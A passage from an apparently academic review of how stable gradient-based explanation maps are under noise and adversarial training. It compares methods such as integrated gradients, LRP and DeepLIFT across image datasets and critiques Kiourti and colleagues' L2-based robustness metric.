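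Kamath and colleagues report that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets. Their evidence is a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, which they tested only with random-sign perturbation. The table shows how much higher or lower each method scored on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one:

| Method | Change in top-k overlap | Change in 3-LENS recall |
|---|---|---|
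| Simple gradients | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Input × gradient | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| GradSHAP | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| LRP | +0.13 | +0.17 |
| DeepLIFT | +0.27 | +0.21 |

Adversarial training made four of the six methods less stable when measured by overlap, but made four of the six more stable when measured by 3-LENS recall. The GradSHAP row may contain an error, since its scores on the adversarially trained network are almost identical to those for input × gradient, although the two methods differ by 0.10 in overlap on the ordinary network. Changes in 3-LENS are also hard to interpret without knowing the score expected by chance.

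Dataset size does not obviously explain the differences either. Under random-sign noise, adversarial training changed the overlap for integrated gradients by −0.05 on MNIST, +0.34 on Fashion-MNIST, +0.08 on the flower photographs and −0.07 on ImageNet. The training therefore helped on the flower dataset, which has only 1,360 images, but not on MNIST, which has 70,000 small ones. A defence can work against an attack and still make maps less stable under noise, as happened on MNIST.

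Kiourti and colleagues object to such comparisons because they mix up the network and the explanation method. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted label in about half of the altered copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 did so in 85 per cent. An explanation should be free to change in those cases. Their metric, the average L2 distance described earlier, therefore compares only inputs that satisfy

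|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the network's score for the predicted class before it becomes a probability.

To find these inputs, they train a separate image generator for each test image. But their training formula, as printed, penalises only images whose class score has fallen by less than δ. This pushes the generator towards the edge of the permitted range or beyond it, so the average may not represent all similar inputs.

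The metric also does not solve the earlier problems. A constant map would get the best possible value of 0, and an average over generated images does not measure the worst case. The metric is also awkward for judging defences that work through training. Kiourti and colleagues want a method's robustness score to be independent of how well the network was trained, so the closer their metric comes to that aim, the less it can detect improvements in the network.
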